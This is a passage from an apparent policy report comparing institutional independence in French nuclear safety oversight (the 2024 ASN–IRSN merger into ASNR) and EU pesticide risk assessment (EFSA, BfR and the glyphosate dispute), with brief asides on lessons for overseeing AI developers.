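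Governments took two decades to reorganise. At first the state's reactor safety experts worked inside the Atomic Energy Commission, whose job was to develop nuclear power, while the successor to Pellerin's office dealt with radiation and health. A 2001 law merged the two into a separate institute, IRSN. The regulator remained a department answering to ministers until a law of 13 June 2006 on transparency and security in nuclear matters made it an independent authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). According to ANCCLI's *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (2026), a joint press release for the law's twentieth anniversary, the same law also created a High Committee for Transparency and Information on Nuclear Security (HCTISN) and gave a legal basis to the local information commissions around nuclear sites. Some of those commissions, whose national federation is ANCCLI, had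 existed since 1981 under a prime minister's circular.

IRSN assessed risks for the regulator and also informed the public directly. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. IRSN calculated that the release had most probably happened between the Volga and the Urals, and said the levels in France were harmless. It published its reasoning in November, while Russia denied any accident. In 1986, no French institution had been able to check the work of Pellerin's office.

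IRSN, though, had weaker formal protection than ASN. Five ministries supervised it, the government appointed its director general, and its money came mostly from the state budget and partly from a levy on nuclear operators. ASN had a college of five commissioners, as does the merged authority. ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* explains that commissioners serve six years and cannot be reappointed. The President of the Republic chooses three, and the presidents of the two houses of Parliament choose one each. Only the other commissioners can end a member's term early, and only for a serious breach of duty.

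### The High Committee and the local commissions

The High Committee is a forum that, in the words of ASN's English-language report for 2017, "informs, discusses and debates" nuclear activities and their safety. Four of its 40 members come from Parliament. The other 36 seats are divided equally among six groups: the local commissions, environmental and patients' associations, nuclear operators, trade unions, specialists chosen for their knowledge, and the regulator together with government departments. Operators, the regulator and the departments must give the committee the documents it needs, subject to secrecy laws. It can commission studies, and it publishes its opinions.

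The committee's broad membership gives its opinions a legitimacy that a committee of officials would lack, because a company and a group that wants to close the company's reactors have both contributed to them. But the members also include the firms whose conduct is in question. The state funds the committee and provides its secretariat, which is apparently modest, since the contact address for journalists in June 2026 was a Gmail account. ANCCLI and the High Committee itself credit the committee with better public information about two serious faults: defects in the steel of the reactor vessel at Flamanville, in Normandy, and corrosion cracks in the pipes of several other reactors.

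The 35 local commissions watch particular sites. The elected council of the département, roughly a county, sets up each commission and chooses its members within legal limits. Local politicians must hold at least half the seats, and environmental groups and unions have guaranteed places. The operator and the regulator attend but cannot vote. A commission can demand documents from both, pay for its own measurements or health studies, and ask to visit a site after an incident. None of the AI bodies described so far has a comparable right to see a developer's documents.

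The commissions' weak point is funding. They question the regulator on behalf of the neighbours, but they live on grants from local authorities and from the regulator itself. The 2006 law allowed the state to give some of them a share of the tax on nuclear sites, which would have made them less dependent on the regulator, but ministers did not implement the provision. The commissions mostly help residents understand information about nuclear sites. ANCCLI's members argue that putting data online is not enough if a resident can't follow it, and they call their aim *limpidité*, or clarity, as opposed to mere transparency.

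### Eight welds at Flamanville

Before 2025, a typical case began when ASN sent IRSN a written question about a file from EDF, the state-controlled company that runs France's reactors. IRSN's engineers studied the file, questioned EDF and wrote an opinion with recommendations. On the largest matters, ASN also consulted a standing group of outside experts. ASN then made the decision and was free to ignore the advice. A 2015 law required IRSN to publish its opinions to ASN. IRSN had to consult ASN on the arrangements for publication, but ASN could not veto the content. In 2024, IRSN produced 399 documents for ASN, 179 of them formal opinions, according to slides by ASNR (2025).

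The new reactor at Flamanville shows what early publication could do. Its designers assumed the main steam pipes were too well made to burst, so they did not plan fully for a burst. Some of the welds turned out to fall short of the promised quality. Eight of these were very hard to reach, because they lay where the pipes pass through the wall of the reactor building. EDF proposed to leave those eight unrepaired and prove by tests that they were safe enough.

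In April 2019 IRSN advised that EDF should repair them, and published its opinion. The standing group of experts took a similar view that month. EDF then asked to start the reactor first and do the repairs around 2024, but ASN refused in June. EDF later added €1.5 billion to the estimated cost and moved the loading of fuel to the end of 2022, a date it also missed.

IRSN and ASN agreed about the welds, but IRSN's recommendation to repair them was public for about two months before ASN decided. The government owned more than four-fifths of EDF's shares and had strong reason to want the reactor running. Publication made a quiet concession to EDF much more difficult, because ASN would have had to explain in public why it had overruled its advisers. ASN might well have refused EDF anyway, since its own engineers had been strict about the pipes, and nobody can show that publication changed the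 outcome.

### Defeat in 2023, law in 2024

The government announced in February 2023 that it would break up IRSN, a few days after President Macron had discussed nuclear policy privately with ministers. It added the reform to a bill on speeding up reactor construction that was already before Parliament, without the impact study that a separate bill would have needed. IRSN's staff went on strike. On 15 March the National Assembly rejected the proposal and voted for an amendment that kept both IRSN and the regulator.

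The government tried again more carefully. In July 2023 the parliamentary office for science and technology (OPECST), a committee drawn from both houses, recommended a single authority that would keep research and expertise together. A separate bill followed in December, passed the Assembly narrowly in March 2024 and became law on 21 May. The new Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) opened on 1 January 2025 with all of ASN and nearly all of IRSN. IRSN's defence experts moved elsewhere under a decree of 3 January, listed in ASNR's *Les actualités réglementaires* (2026).

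The law's full title refers to organising the oversight of nuclear safety "to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry". This shows the public why ministers wanted the reform, and it will not reassure sceptics, even though the regulator has no duty to promote the industry and nothing in the title obliges it to approve anything.

### The case for one authority

Ministers argued mainly that the merger would speed up decisions. France wants to build several large reactors, keep the old ones running longer and license small ones, of which about ten designs are under study. Under the old system, two organisations handled each important file and both questioned the same company about it, whereas a merged authority can hold one set of meetings. It is uncertain how much time this saves, because much of the delay in nuclear projects has other causes. The new Flamanville reactor was connected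 to the grid about 12 years late, and poor workmanship and repeated redesign contributed far more to that delay than the exchange of letters between ASN and IRSN.

The government also wanted the state to speak with one voice in an emergency. People deciding whether to leave their homes need one clear instruction, and slightly different figures from two official bodies could do harm. ASNR now runs a single crisis centre at Fontenay-aux-Roses, near Paris, which it tested in exercises at the end of 2024. The argument for one voice is strong in the first hours of an accident but weaker afterwards, when people want to know how much was released and whether the authorities told the truth. Agreement between two separate bodies would then be reassuring, but France more or less had only one official voice after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

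The argument about skills is harder to dispute. Specialists in the ageing of reactor steel or the spread of radioactive plumes are scarce, and companies in an expanding industry will compete for them. An authority with about 2,100 staff can offer longer careers than two smaller bodies, and its site inspectors and physics specialists can work together.

The merger also made the experts formally more independent, because it moved them from an institute that answered to five ministries to an authority that takes no instructions from ministers. Critics of the reform tended not to mention this. IRSN had never been safely independent of the government, which could announce the institute's end within days of a closed meeting.

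According to HCTISN's (2023) opinion on the bill, the government argued that the merger would improve transparency because ASN's legal duty of openness would extend to everything the new authority did, including expert assessment and research.

### The case against

Opponents of the merger held that whoever makes a decision should not control the assessment behind it. IRSN's unions argued this from the start, and European food law follows the same logic by assigning risk assessment and decisions about risk to different institutions. A separate institute has its own director, reputation and reasons to be exact, whereas experts inside the regulator work for the same director general as the officials who decide. Engineers there may soften their findings without being told to, because they have learned which wording leads to lengthy discussions.

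A merger also changes who can notice that an opinion has been softened. In an amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website, members of the left-wing group La France insoumise called for the experts' position to be published before it reached the commissioners. They argued that this would guarantee that nobody adjusted it afterwards to suit the decision-maker. The High Committee raised a related objection, that the authority receiving the advice would alone set the terms on which the public saw it.

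Opponents also feared that the merger would take up managers' time and prompt staff to consider other jobs just as the regulator faced its heaviest workload in decades. This objection concerns timing and would fade if the merger went well.

Foreign examples could not settle the debate over the merger. Many respected regulators employ their own experts, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States. But the commission also publishes many of its staff's recommendations to the commissioners, records how each commissioner voted, and has a formal procedure for employees who dissent on a safety question. Joining experts to a regulator therefore need not hide their disagreements, but internal rules must then keep those disagreements visible, as institutional separation did before. In France, the merged regulator wrote most of those rules itself.

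### The rules that ASNR wrote

The bill's rapporteur in the Assembly, Armand (2024), proposed in *Amendement n° CE84* that ASNR should set the terms for publishing expert results in its own internal rules, and the committee agreed. ANCCLI (2024), which represents the local commissions, wanted an outside check and asked for a commission under OPECST and the High Committee to verify that the rules met the principles of transparency. Parliament secured only a chance for OPECST to examine the draft. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing on the draft, the crucial points were the separation of experts from decision-makers and the publication of the experts' work. OPECST was a sympathetic examiner, since it had recommended the merger.

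ASNR's five commissioners adopted the rules on 21 January 2025, in *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025). The rules do separate experts from the staff who prepare decisions, but only file by file. When the team preparing a decision asks for an expert opinion, nobody on that team may sit on the expert team. The manager who signs off the opinion must have had no part in preparing the decision and must not be due to take it. Two engineers who have to be on separate teams for one reactor can therefore work on the same team for the next.

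Other clauses bring the two teams closer. Their leaders agree the wording of the questions and meet regularly to keep the teams' work consistent. Disagreements settled in those meetings do not appear in the published opinion, although consistency is a sensible aim. If necessary, notably in an emergency, the decision-maker may take a position before the experts have finished, and need only tell both teams beforehand. However, senior experts who spot a serious problem can press for a formal request, or start an assessment themselves after discussing it with the other managers.

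The regulator must publish its expert opinions, which addresses the worst fears of 2023. But by default it publishes each opinion at the same time as the decision it informed. The commissioners may release an opinion earlier, for instance to help the public take part. The duty does not cover the longer technical report that may accompany an opinion. Opinions from the standing groups of outside experts follow the same timetable because, according to ASNR's (2026) text on those groups, their advice counts as expertise.

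Under these rules, IRSN's opinion on the eight welds would normally have been published in June 2019, on the day ASN announced its decision. When EDF asked ASN for a delay, no expert opinion opposing it would have been public.

The timetable is even looser where the government decides and ASNR only advises. ASNR's advice and the experts' opinion then come out together as soon as possible after the government's decision, or before it if ASNR arranges this with the minister concerned. Ministers take the largest decisions, including whether to authorise a new reactor.

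ASNR has continued to publish its expert opinions. In April 2025 it put up a web page listing them for each month since the merger, much as IRSN used to (ASNR, 2025). In *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, Olivier Gupta counts the publication arrangements among the first year's achievements. He is ASNR's director general, so both the experts and the teams that prepare decisions report to him.

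### Staff and money since the merger

ASNR employed 2,126 people at the end of 2025. Of these, 1,607 had private-law contracts, the type IRSN used, and 495 were public servants, like most of ASN's staff. Managers spent much of the first year joining up computer systems, pay and staff representation. The safety experts still had their own directorates, but a reorganisation of the core directorates was due to go to staff representatives in the spring of 2026. Gupta says the reorganisation's principles are compatible with the 2024 law. If it mixes experts and decision teams more closely, the rules for each file will be the main thing keeping them apart.

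He also wants people to move between ASNR and the companies it oversees, because this spreads knowledge and a culture of safety and because a regulator that forbids such moves will struggle to recruit. An ethics commission advises on doubtful cases. It first met in December 2025, almost a year after the merger. ASNR's president appoints its members for renewable three-year terms but cannot remove them without their consent. ASNR's commissioners must stand aside from any file involving a firm that paid them in the previous three years.

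ASNR's budget has turned out worse than promised. In *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026), published in May, its commissioners objected that the government's plan for 2026 to 2028 cut about €30 million from a yearly operating budget of €135 million. They wrote that the cuts fell largely on the authority's core work, especially research. They asked the government to return to the 2025 budget, cancel the loss of ten posts planned for 2027 and 2028, and restore six researchers' posts lost in the merger.

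This is good evidence that the commissioners will contradict ministers in public. It also shows a budget problem that the 2023 debate mostly missed. When IRSN was separate, its research had its own budget line, and a cut to it was a visible act by a minister. Now one management divides a shrinking sum between research, inspections and support services, and the quick savings come from the scientific work on which future expert opinions will be based.

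ASNR must also answer to OPECST for the merger. It sent Parliament a five-year estimate of its needs in summer 2025 and was due to deliver a second report on the reform in 2026. Foreign regulators will peer-review ASNR in 2027, and their review may be more searching because, unlike Parliament, they did not pass the merger law.

### Opinion no. 18 and the roadmap

The 2024 law requires ASNR to tell the High Committee and OPECST on which subjects it will involve the public, and how. ASNR asked the High Committee for advice before settling its policy. A working group of about 15 members, drawn from all the committee's constituencies, met six times, and the committee adopted its opinion no. 18 on 9 April 2026. On 5 May ASNR explained to the committee how it had responded. It published the resulting policy in June, saying that it had also taken up proposals from the local commissions (ASNR, 2026).

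ASNR's *Feuille de route dialogue avec la société* (2026) begins by stating that dialogue does not mean sharing the decision, which remains ASNR's alone. ASNR will still meet the High Committee every year to choose the subjects that need most openness. It will consult outsiders on some of the questions it puts to its experts, hold technical discussions during the assessment, let a few observers into meetings of the standing groups, and explain afterwards what difference the public's comments made. It intends to let every local commission send observers to inspections, if the operator agrees. It also promises to make its scientific knowledge available and to point out the uncertainties and controversies.

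If ASNR keeps these promises, the technical discussions could make up for much of what the publication timetable takes away, since local commissions would hear the experts' worries before the decision. Something similar happened in October 2024, in the last months of the old system, when the federation of local commissions held two online meetings on EDF's plans for the next safety review of its oldest reactors. The meetings covered both IRSN's assessment and the regulator's draft position. The federation then wrote a detailed opinion, and in March 2025 ASNR explained to it how its points had been handled. But the participants in such discussions are mostly specialists and local activists with time to spare, and ASNR chooses which files to discuss, whereas IRSN's website was open to anybody, including journalists and EDF's shareholders.

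The High Committee has remained polite. In the anniversary press release, issued jointly with ASNR, the committee's president, Christine Noiville, called nuclear transparency a reality that France must still strengthen "on many points". The same release states that ASNR researches, assesses, decides and inspects in complete independence. A committee set up to keep watch on openness might have done better to publish its own statement. Its members have also lost a simple way of checking what the regulator tells them, because they can no longer put the same question to ASN and IRSN and compare the answers.

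### Can the public still see a disagreement?

In principle, the public can see when ASNR's commissioners disagree with its experts, though usually only late in the process. A reader can compare the decision with the experts' opinion on the day both are published, and the two documents should show whether the commissioners rejected a recommendation. The commissioners meet in private. Their rules provide for a vote whenever one of them asks, but don't call for publishing the count or any dissenting view. The public will probably never learn of a disagreement that the expert and decision-making teams resolve between themselves, or that a commissioner loses.

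The main thing the merger has removed is the period in which a disagreement could still affect the outcome. ASNR's commissioners can restore it by publishing the experts' opinions early, so their practice will matter more than the text of the rules. One important upcoming case is EDF's application to build two large reactors at Penly, on the Channel coast. ASNR expects to advise the government on the draft authorisation at the end of 2026. Unless the minister and ASNR agree otherwise, the experts' opinions behind that advice can stay unpublished until the government has signed the authorisation.

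## Independent assessors in a scientific dispute: food safety and glyphosate

In contrast to the French nuclear merger, Europe has since 2002 had one set of institutions judge how dangerous a food or pesticide is and another decide whether to allow it. From 2015, a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate tested this separation. Critics accused the assessors more of relying on evidence from the manufacturers than of obeying ministers.

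### After mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, badly damaged the credibility of officials who had been judging a risk and protecting a market at the same time. British ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably passed to people, causing a fatal brain illness. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 1997 that the European Commission had put the beef market ahead of public health. The Commission's own departments ran the committees that gave it scientific advice, so outsiders could not separate the science from the trade policy.

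The EU responded with a new food law and a new agency, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A text on the site EU Monitor, apparently the Commission's explanation of a later reform, calls the separation of risk assessment from risk management "the single biggest innovation" of the 2002 law.

Germany was thought to be free of BSE until November 2000, when tests found the first infected cow born in the country. Two federal ministers resigned within two months. In 2002 parliament dissolved the federal institute for consumer health protection and divided most of its staff and money between two new bodies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety, as BfR's *Theorie und Praxis der Risikobewertung* (2003) recounts. BfR assesses the science, while the Federal Office takes protective measures and authorises pesticides. BfR's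 brochure *Das Bundesinstitut für Risikobewertung auf einen Blick* traces the institute's founding to the credibility that consumer health protection had lost in the BSE crisis.

### The right to speak

Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) gives EFSA an explicit right to speak: "the Authority shall communicate on its own initiative in the fields within its mission". The Commission keeps the right to announce its own decisions about what action to take. Article 29 also lets EFSA issue scientific opinions that nobody has requested, and Article 38 obliges it to publish its opinions without delay, including any minority views. Under a softer clause, EFSA must work closely with the Commission and the member states so that their messages are coherent. This could create pressure on EFSA, but it gives nobody a veto.

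BfR's founding act, the *Gesetz zur Neuorganisation des gesundheitlichen Verbraucherschutzes und der Lebensmittelsicherheit* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2002), limits the minister's control over the institute. The result is similar to a power to act on its own initiative, though the act never uses the words "own initiative". Paragraph 2 lists informing the public about health risks and the institute's other findings among BfR's tasks, and frees its scientific assessments from instructions. Paragraph 8 limits the ministry's supervision of both activities to checking that BfR obeys the law, so a minister who thinks a warning is badly timed has no legal ground for stopping it. These clauses were still in force when the glyphosate dispute began, according to the version of the act that the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz) published in 2015.

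The German ministry has other means of influence. It approves BfR's budget and charter, controls the top appointments, and may send representatives to the directors' meetings, where they can speak at any time. The Wissenschaftsrat, which advises German governments on science, noted in its *Stellungnahme zum Bundesinstitut für Risikobewertung (BfR), Berlin* (2024) that scientists lead the selection of BfR's department heads but not of its president and vice-president, and recommended a scientist-led procedure for those two posts as well. The council had no complaint about the ministry's behaviour and praised its care in respecting BfR's freedom from instructions.

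EFSA depends on several institutions. Its management board appoints the executive director from the Commission's shortlist for a renewable five-year term and can remove the director by a majority vote. Under a 2019 reform, the board has one member from each EU country, two from the Commission, two from the European Parliament and four from interest groups, including industry. The national governments that nominate most of the board also vote on whether to approve pesticides. Board members must promise to act in the public interest. They don't write the scientific opinions, but they appoint the experts who write many of them.

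Neither body takes money from the companies it assesses. EFSA is funded by the EU budget, contributions from a few neighbouring countries and small charges for services such as training. BfR spent about €129.8 million in 2022 and had 880 staff on its core budget. It raised about €9.6 million more from outside, nearly all of it from the EU, the German government, EFSA and Germany's main research funder. The Wissenschaftsrat notes that BfR seeks no industry funding, to protect its independence.

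### Declaring interests

Every year, members of EFSA's board and scientific panels must declare in writing any interests that might prejudice their independence. At each meeting, they must also declare any interests that bear on the agenda. EFSA publishes these declarations, unlike the UN's AI panel. The EU regulation also forbids governments and employers from giving panel members instructions that conflict with their duties. Commission officials may attend panel meetings but may not try to influence the discussion.

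The regulation doesn't define which interests should disqualify an expert. EFSA defines them in its own policy, and in 2017 it introduced a two-year waiting period for people who had recently worked for industry. The BfR act contains no rules on experts' interests, so BfR staff are subject to the general rules for German public servants.

### Two answers in eight months

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup, which the American company Monsanto began selling in the 1970s. The EU first approved glyphosate in 2002 and later had to decide whether to renew the approval. Manufacturers submit a dossier, and one member state drafts an assessment. EFSA then organises a review by experts from the other countries and publishes a conclusion. The Commission and national governments make the decision. Germany drafted the glyphosate assessment, and BfR wrote the part on human health. At the end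 of 2013 it sent EFSA a draft that found no cancer risk.

On 20 March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Seventeen experts from 11 countries had reviewed the research and found limited evidence of cancer in people, mainly of non-Hodgkin lymphoma among farm workers, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals.

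The Commission asked EFSA to take this into account, and BfR wrote an addendum to its draft. On 12 November 2015 EFSA published its conclusion that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". All but one of the national experts agreed. Two weeks later 96 scientists wrote to the European health commissioner, calling the assessment by BfR and EFSA scientifically unacceptable and asking him to disregard it.

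A member of the public who wanted to know whether to stop using the weedkiller now had two official answers, each from a scientific body rather than a ministry.

### Hazard and risk explain part of it

The standard explanation is that IARC assessed a hazard and the European bodies assessed a risk. In EU food law, a hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, while a risk also depends on how likely and severe the harm is. IARC groups substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, whatever the dose. Its "probably carcinogenic" group also includes red meat and night-shift work, and the classification doesn't measure how dangerous ordinary exposure is. By contrast, EFSA set a daily intake that it considered safe over a lifetime, 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and compared it with the residues people eat.

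This explanation, which officials often repeated, is correct but does not account for the disagreement. EFSA's own conclusion was about hazard, as it had to be, because EU pesticide law generally bars substances that meet the criteria for a known or presumed human carcinogen, except where exposure is negligible. BfR, EFSA and IARC had therefore all assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer, and they reached different conclusions.

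According to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*, an article on a Romanian food-trade site, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) judges a substance's intrinsic hazard, and EFSA judges the risk at real exposures. ECHA's committee concluded in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, so a body that looked only at hazard also disagreed with IARC.

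### Different evidence, read differently

IARC reviews only publicly available evidence. BfR and EFSA also used the manufacturers' unpublished studies, including long-term experiments on rats and mice fed glyphosate. Each side had a reasonable case. The company studies followed international test guidelines, and regulators could inspect the data on individual animals, which journals rarely print. But the companies had paid for the studies, and scientists outside the regulatory system could not check them.

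The two sides also assessed somewhat different things. IARC included studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals besides glyphosate. EFSA's conclusion covered glyphosate alone, because under EU law national authorities assess the finished products. IARC's approach was closer to what farmers and gardeners are exposed to, since they spray the finished products. In 2016 the EU banned one of the added chemicals, a tallow-based compound that helps the weedkiller stick to leaves, from glyphosate products because of its toxicity.

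The most revealing difference was in the statistics. The companies' reports had mostly compared each group of dosed animals with the untreated group. IARC's experts also tested whether tumours became more common as the dose rose, which can detect an effect that these comparisons miss. BfR acknowledged in its addendum that it had at first relied on the statistics in the company reports. When it tested for trends itself, it found significant increases in some mouse tumours, which its draft had not mentioned.

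BfR still concluded that glyphosate probably did not cause the increases, because they did not recur consistently from study to study, some appeared only at extremely high doses, and the tumour rates fell within the range seen in untreated mice in earlier experiments. The 96 scientists thought that BfR had used those earlier experiments wrongly. Specialists disagree on this point, but someone who accepts BfR's conclusion could still be troubled that another body had to prompt the calculation.

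### Copied text and company ties

In January 2019 the plagiarism specialist Stefan Weber and the biochemist Helmut Burtscher-Schaden published a comparison, commissioned by members of the European Parliament, of BfR's report with the manufacturers' dossier. In the chapters on published studies of health effects, they classified nearly three-quarters of the text as copied and about half as plagiarised. The copied passages included the companies' description of how they had selected and judged the literature, which BfR had presented as its own method. Burtscher-Schaden worked for the environmental group Global 2000, which opposed glyphosate, but anyone could repeat the comparison.

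BfR denied any deception. It said that assessors commonly reuse passages from an application once they have checked them and agree with them, and that its scientists had evaluated the original studies. That is a fair account of regulatory practice, since a regulator's report need not be original and rewriting a correct summary wastes time. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden also found no plagiarism in the chapters on the companies' own studies, where BfR had marked its comments as its own. But independent scientists had reported harm in the published studies, and the companies had reasons to judge those studies harshly. A reader of the BfR report could not tell which judgements of them came from Monsanto.

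Critics also objected that employees of BASF and Bayer, both pesticide makers, sat on a BfR advisory commission on pesticides. BfR answered that the commission had played no part in assessing glyphosate. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in 2017 that nearly half the experts on EFSA's panels had financial conflicts of interest. EFSA rejected the group's criteria as too broad, and its staff and national experts, not a panel, had written the glyphosate conclusion. IARC's critics in turn pointed out that an invited specialist at its meeting, who also organised the letter of the 96, had taken paid work from lawyers suing Monsanto. He denied that this affected his view of the evidence.

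Declarations of interest can reveal that a panel member owns shares in Bayer, but not where a paragraph in an assessment came from.

### The court opens the studies

EFSA published its conclusion in 2015 but refused to release much of the evidence behind it, because the manufacturers claimed that disclosure would harm their commercial interests. Two sets of applicants took EFSA to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Anthony Tweedale wanted two toxicity studies used in setting the safe daily intake. Four Green members of the European Parliament, including Michèle Rivasi, co-founder of the French radiation laboratory CRIIRAD, wanted the methods and results of the unpublished cancer studies.

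On 7 March 2019 the court annulled both refusals. EU law presumes that the public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment overrides commercial interests, and the court held that such information includes studies of a pesticide's effects after farmers spray it.

The applicants won, but the EU had already renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in December 2017, more than a year before the judgment. Throughout, EFSA had an unusually strong right to publish its opinions and used it, but outsiders could not check its glyphosate opinion against the evidence.

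### The reform of 2019

More than a million Europeans signed a formal petition, called a European Citizens' Initiative, to ban glyphosate. The Commission refused the ban in December 2017 but promised a law on the transparency of scientific assessments. That law, Regulation 2019/1381, amended the 2002 food law and has applied since 27 March 2021.

The main change is that EFSA must now publish the studies supporting an application as soon as it accepts the application as valid, before judging them. It must also ask the public whether other relevant data exist. A company can still request secrecy for a short list of items, such as its manufacturing process, if it shows that disclosure would significantly harm it. EFSA decides whether to grant the request, and the company can challenge the decision in court. EFSA must always publish findings about foreseeable effects on health, even if the company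 requests secrecy.

The reform also makes it harder for companies to withhold unfavourable studies. Companies and their laboratories must notify EFSA of a study's title, scope, and planned start and end dates. If an applicant later leaves out a notified study without good reason, EFSA cannot accept the application until the company submits the study, and the assessment then starts six months late. But EFSA publishes the notifications only after a company has applied, so if a firm abandons a product after bad results and never applies, the public will probably not learn of the study from EFSA.

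Manufacturers still commission and pay for most of the safety tests. This is defensible, since taxpayers would otherwise pay to develop private products. One clause of the law allows EFSA to commission studies that verify the evidence, but only if the Commission asks for them in "exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results". The Commission therefore has a say in whether anybody repeats the experiments that inform its own decision. An older article does let EFSA commission studies that it needs for its work.

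### The 2023 renewal and the courts

For the next renewal, France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden took over drafting the assessment from Germany, and they too found that glyphosate did not qualify as a carcinogen. Sweden had reportedly supplied the one dissenting expert in 2015. The companies had applied before the new transparency rules took effect, so those rules will first apply in full to glyphosate at a later renewal.

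In July 2023 EFSA announced that it had found no "critical areas of concern". EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects every proposed use of the substance, but many people would take the phrase to mean that there was little to worry about. EFSA also reported a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and gaps in the data on consumers' diets and on one impurity in glyphosate, but these findings reached far fewer people than the headline phrase. National governments twice failed to reach the necessary majority for or against renewal, so the Commission decided alone, and in November 2023 approved glyphosate until December 2033.

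Campaigners have since had mixed results in court, mostly on procedure. In November 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully by routinely extending the earlier approval while the reassessment ran late, according to the Aurelia Stiftung, the German foundation that brought the case. The foundation sued again in September 2026, claiming in *Glyphosat* (2026) that the Commission was refusing to act on the ruling. At the end of October 2026, the French group Agir pour l'Environnement was still waiting for judgment in its case against the 2023 renewal.

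On 4 November 2026 the court dismissed a challenge by the group Antidote Europe. According to European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?*, the group had asked the Commission to review the renewal of glyphosate's approval, citing IARC for the claim that glyphosate causes cancer. The Commission refused, replying that other authorities, including ECHA, had reached a different view. The court could examine only that refusal, not the renewal itself, and would not consider new evidence. *A Toxic Relationship?* argues that the court failed to check the Commission's discretion. The court's limited review also makes the assessors' opinion more important, because a citizen who disagrees with EFSA has little chance of having a judge reassess the science.

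### A retraction after 25 years

In April 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people at expected exposures. Regulators, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, used the review for years. Company emails that emerged in American lawsuits in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had written much of it.

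The journal retracted the review in late 2025. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes the editor, Martin van den Berg, who doubted the authors' independence and the integrity of the cancer studies they presented. According to *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the industry, he wrote that the review based its conclusions solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed at the time. He added that Monsanto might have paid some of the authors without their disclosing it. *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025), from the American farming news service DTN, reported a worldwide uproar.

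In a guest editorial with at least 20 signatories, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) called on the journal to reverse its decision.

The retraction weakens EFSA's conclusion less than the headlines imply. When the emails appeared in 2017, EFSA said the review had carried little weight because EFSA's experts had read the underlying studies themselves. This is plausible, and a good reason for assessors to insist on original data, but it is only partly reassuring because many of those studies were Monsanto's. The ghostwritten summary, though dishonest, did not harm EFSA's assessment if the company's experiments were sound. But if they were flawed, reading the studies would protect the assessment only if the experts could detect the flaws from the written reports.

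Independent experiments are rare, and the most prominent recent one has met with scepticism. In June 2025 a team coordinated by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported more tumours of several kinds in rats given glyphosate or one of two commercial weedkillers from before birth until the age of two. The study used 1,020 rats, and the lowest dose equalled the EU's safe daily intake. BfR's preliminary view was that the study did not justify changing the assessment of glyphosate. It noted that some tumours did not clearly increase with the dose, and asked for the raw data. G4Food reports that ECHA's committee has also declined to reclassify glyphosate, and that EFSA now has six months to say whether the findings change the assessment of risk. BfR was right to want raw data, which critics had also wanted from Monsanto.

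### What the dispute did to credibility

Surveys give only an indirect answer, because their questions rarely name either body. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer poll, 64 per cent of respondents trusted national and European food safety agencies to inform them about food risks, and 57 per cent trusted EU institutions. In a similar poll in 2019, 58 per cent trusted EU institutions, far fewer than trusted scientists or consumer organisations. These figures show no sign of a collapse in trust, though the questions differed and a poll about food in general could miss a loss of trust among people who follow pesticide issues.

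BfR has kept a good reputation with its professional audience. The Wissenschaftsrat found in 2024 that ministries were extremely satisfied with BfR's advice, and it attributed much of BfR's high reputation to its freedom from instructions. The Wissenschaftsrat's assessors also advised BfR to explain its independence and how it works whenever it communicates, which suggests that they did not think the public already understood them.

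The people who lost confidence were probably those paying closest attention. The petitioners asked for a ban on glyphosate and a reform of the approval procedure. Making EFSA more independent of the Commission was not their main aim, and the new law the Commission promised dealt with the quality and independence of the studies themselves.

### Independent assessors, company evidence

BfR took no money from Monsanto, and the German minister could not dictate its conclusions. But it drew its early statistics from the manufacturers' reports and much of its literature review from their dossier. The formal indices that political scientists use to measure regulators' independence would have missed this weakness, which the dispute exposed. Such reliance can arise without corruption, because the company knows its product best and writes the first account of the evidence, and a busy scientist who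 finds no error in that account has little reason to start again.

A body needs its own scientists to resist this, because staff who no longer run experiments will find it harder to spot flaws in other people's. The Wissenschaftsrat warned that research had fallen from about 25 to 20 per cent of BfR's work as parliament gave it more tasks, and that this was the lowest level compatible with good advice.

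AI developers hold a similar advantage over the UN's scientific panel, which relies on some of their figures. Europe's rule on notifying studies could be adapted to AI, so that a developer would have to register a safety test before running it and explain why it later left out any result. Registration would expose missing tests but not badly designed ones, so a public-information body would also have to repeat some of the developers' tests, with a budget it could spend without waiting for the regulator to ask.

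## Public education paid for by the industry it warns about: gambling and tobacco

The EU's food safety authority and its German counterpart take no money from the companies whose products they assess. GambleAware, for years Britain's main source of public education about gambling harm, relied on donations from gambling companies. In the United States, a legal settlement required cigarette makers to pay for the best-known campaign against teenage smoking, which was run by a foundation. People harmed by gambling challenged GambleAware's independence, and a cigarette company challenged the foundation's.

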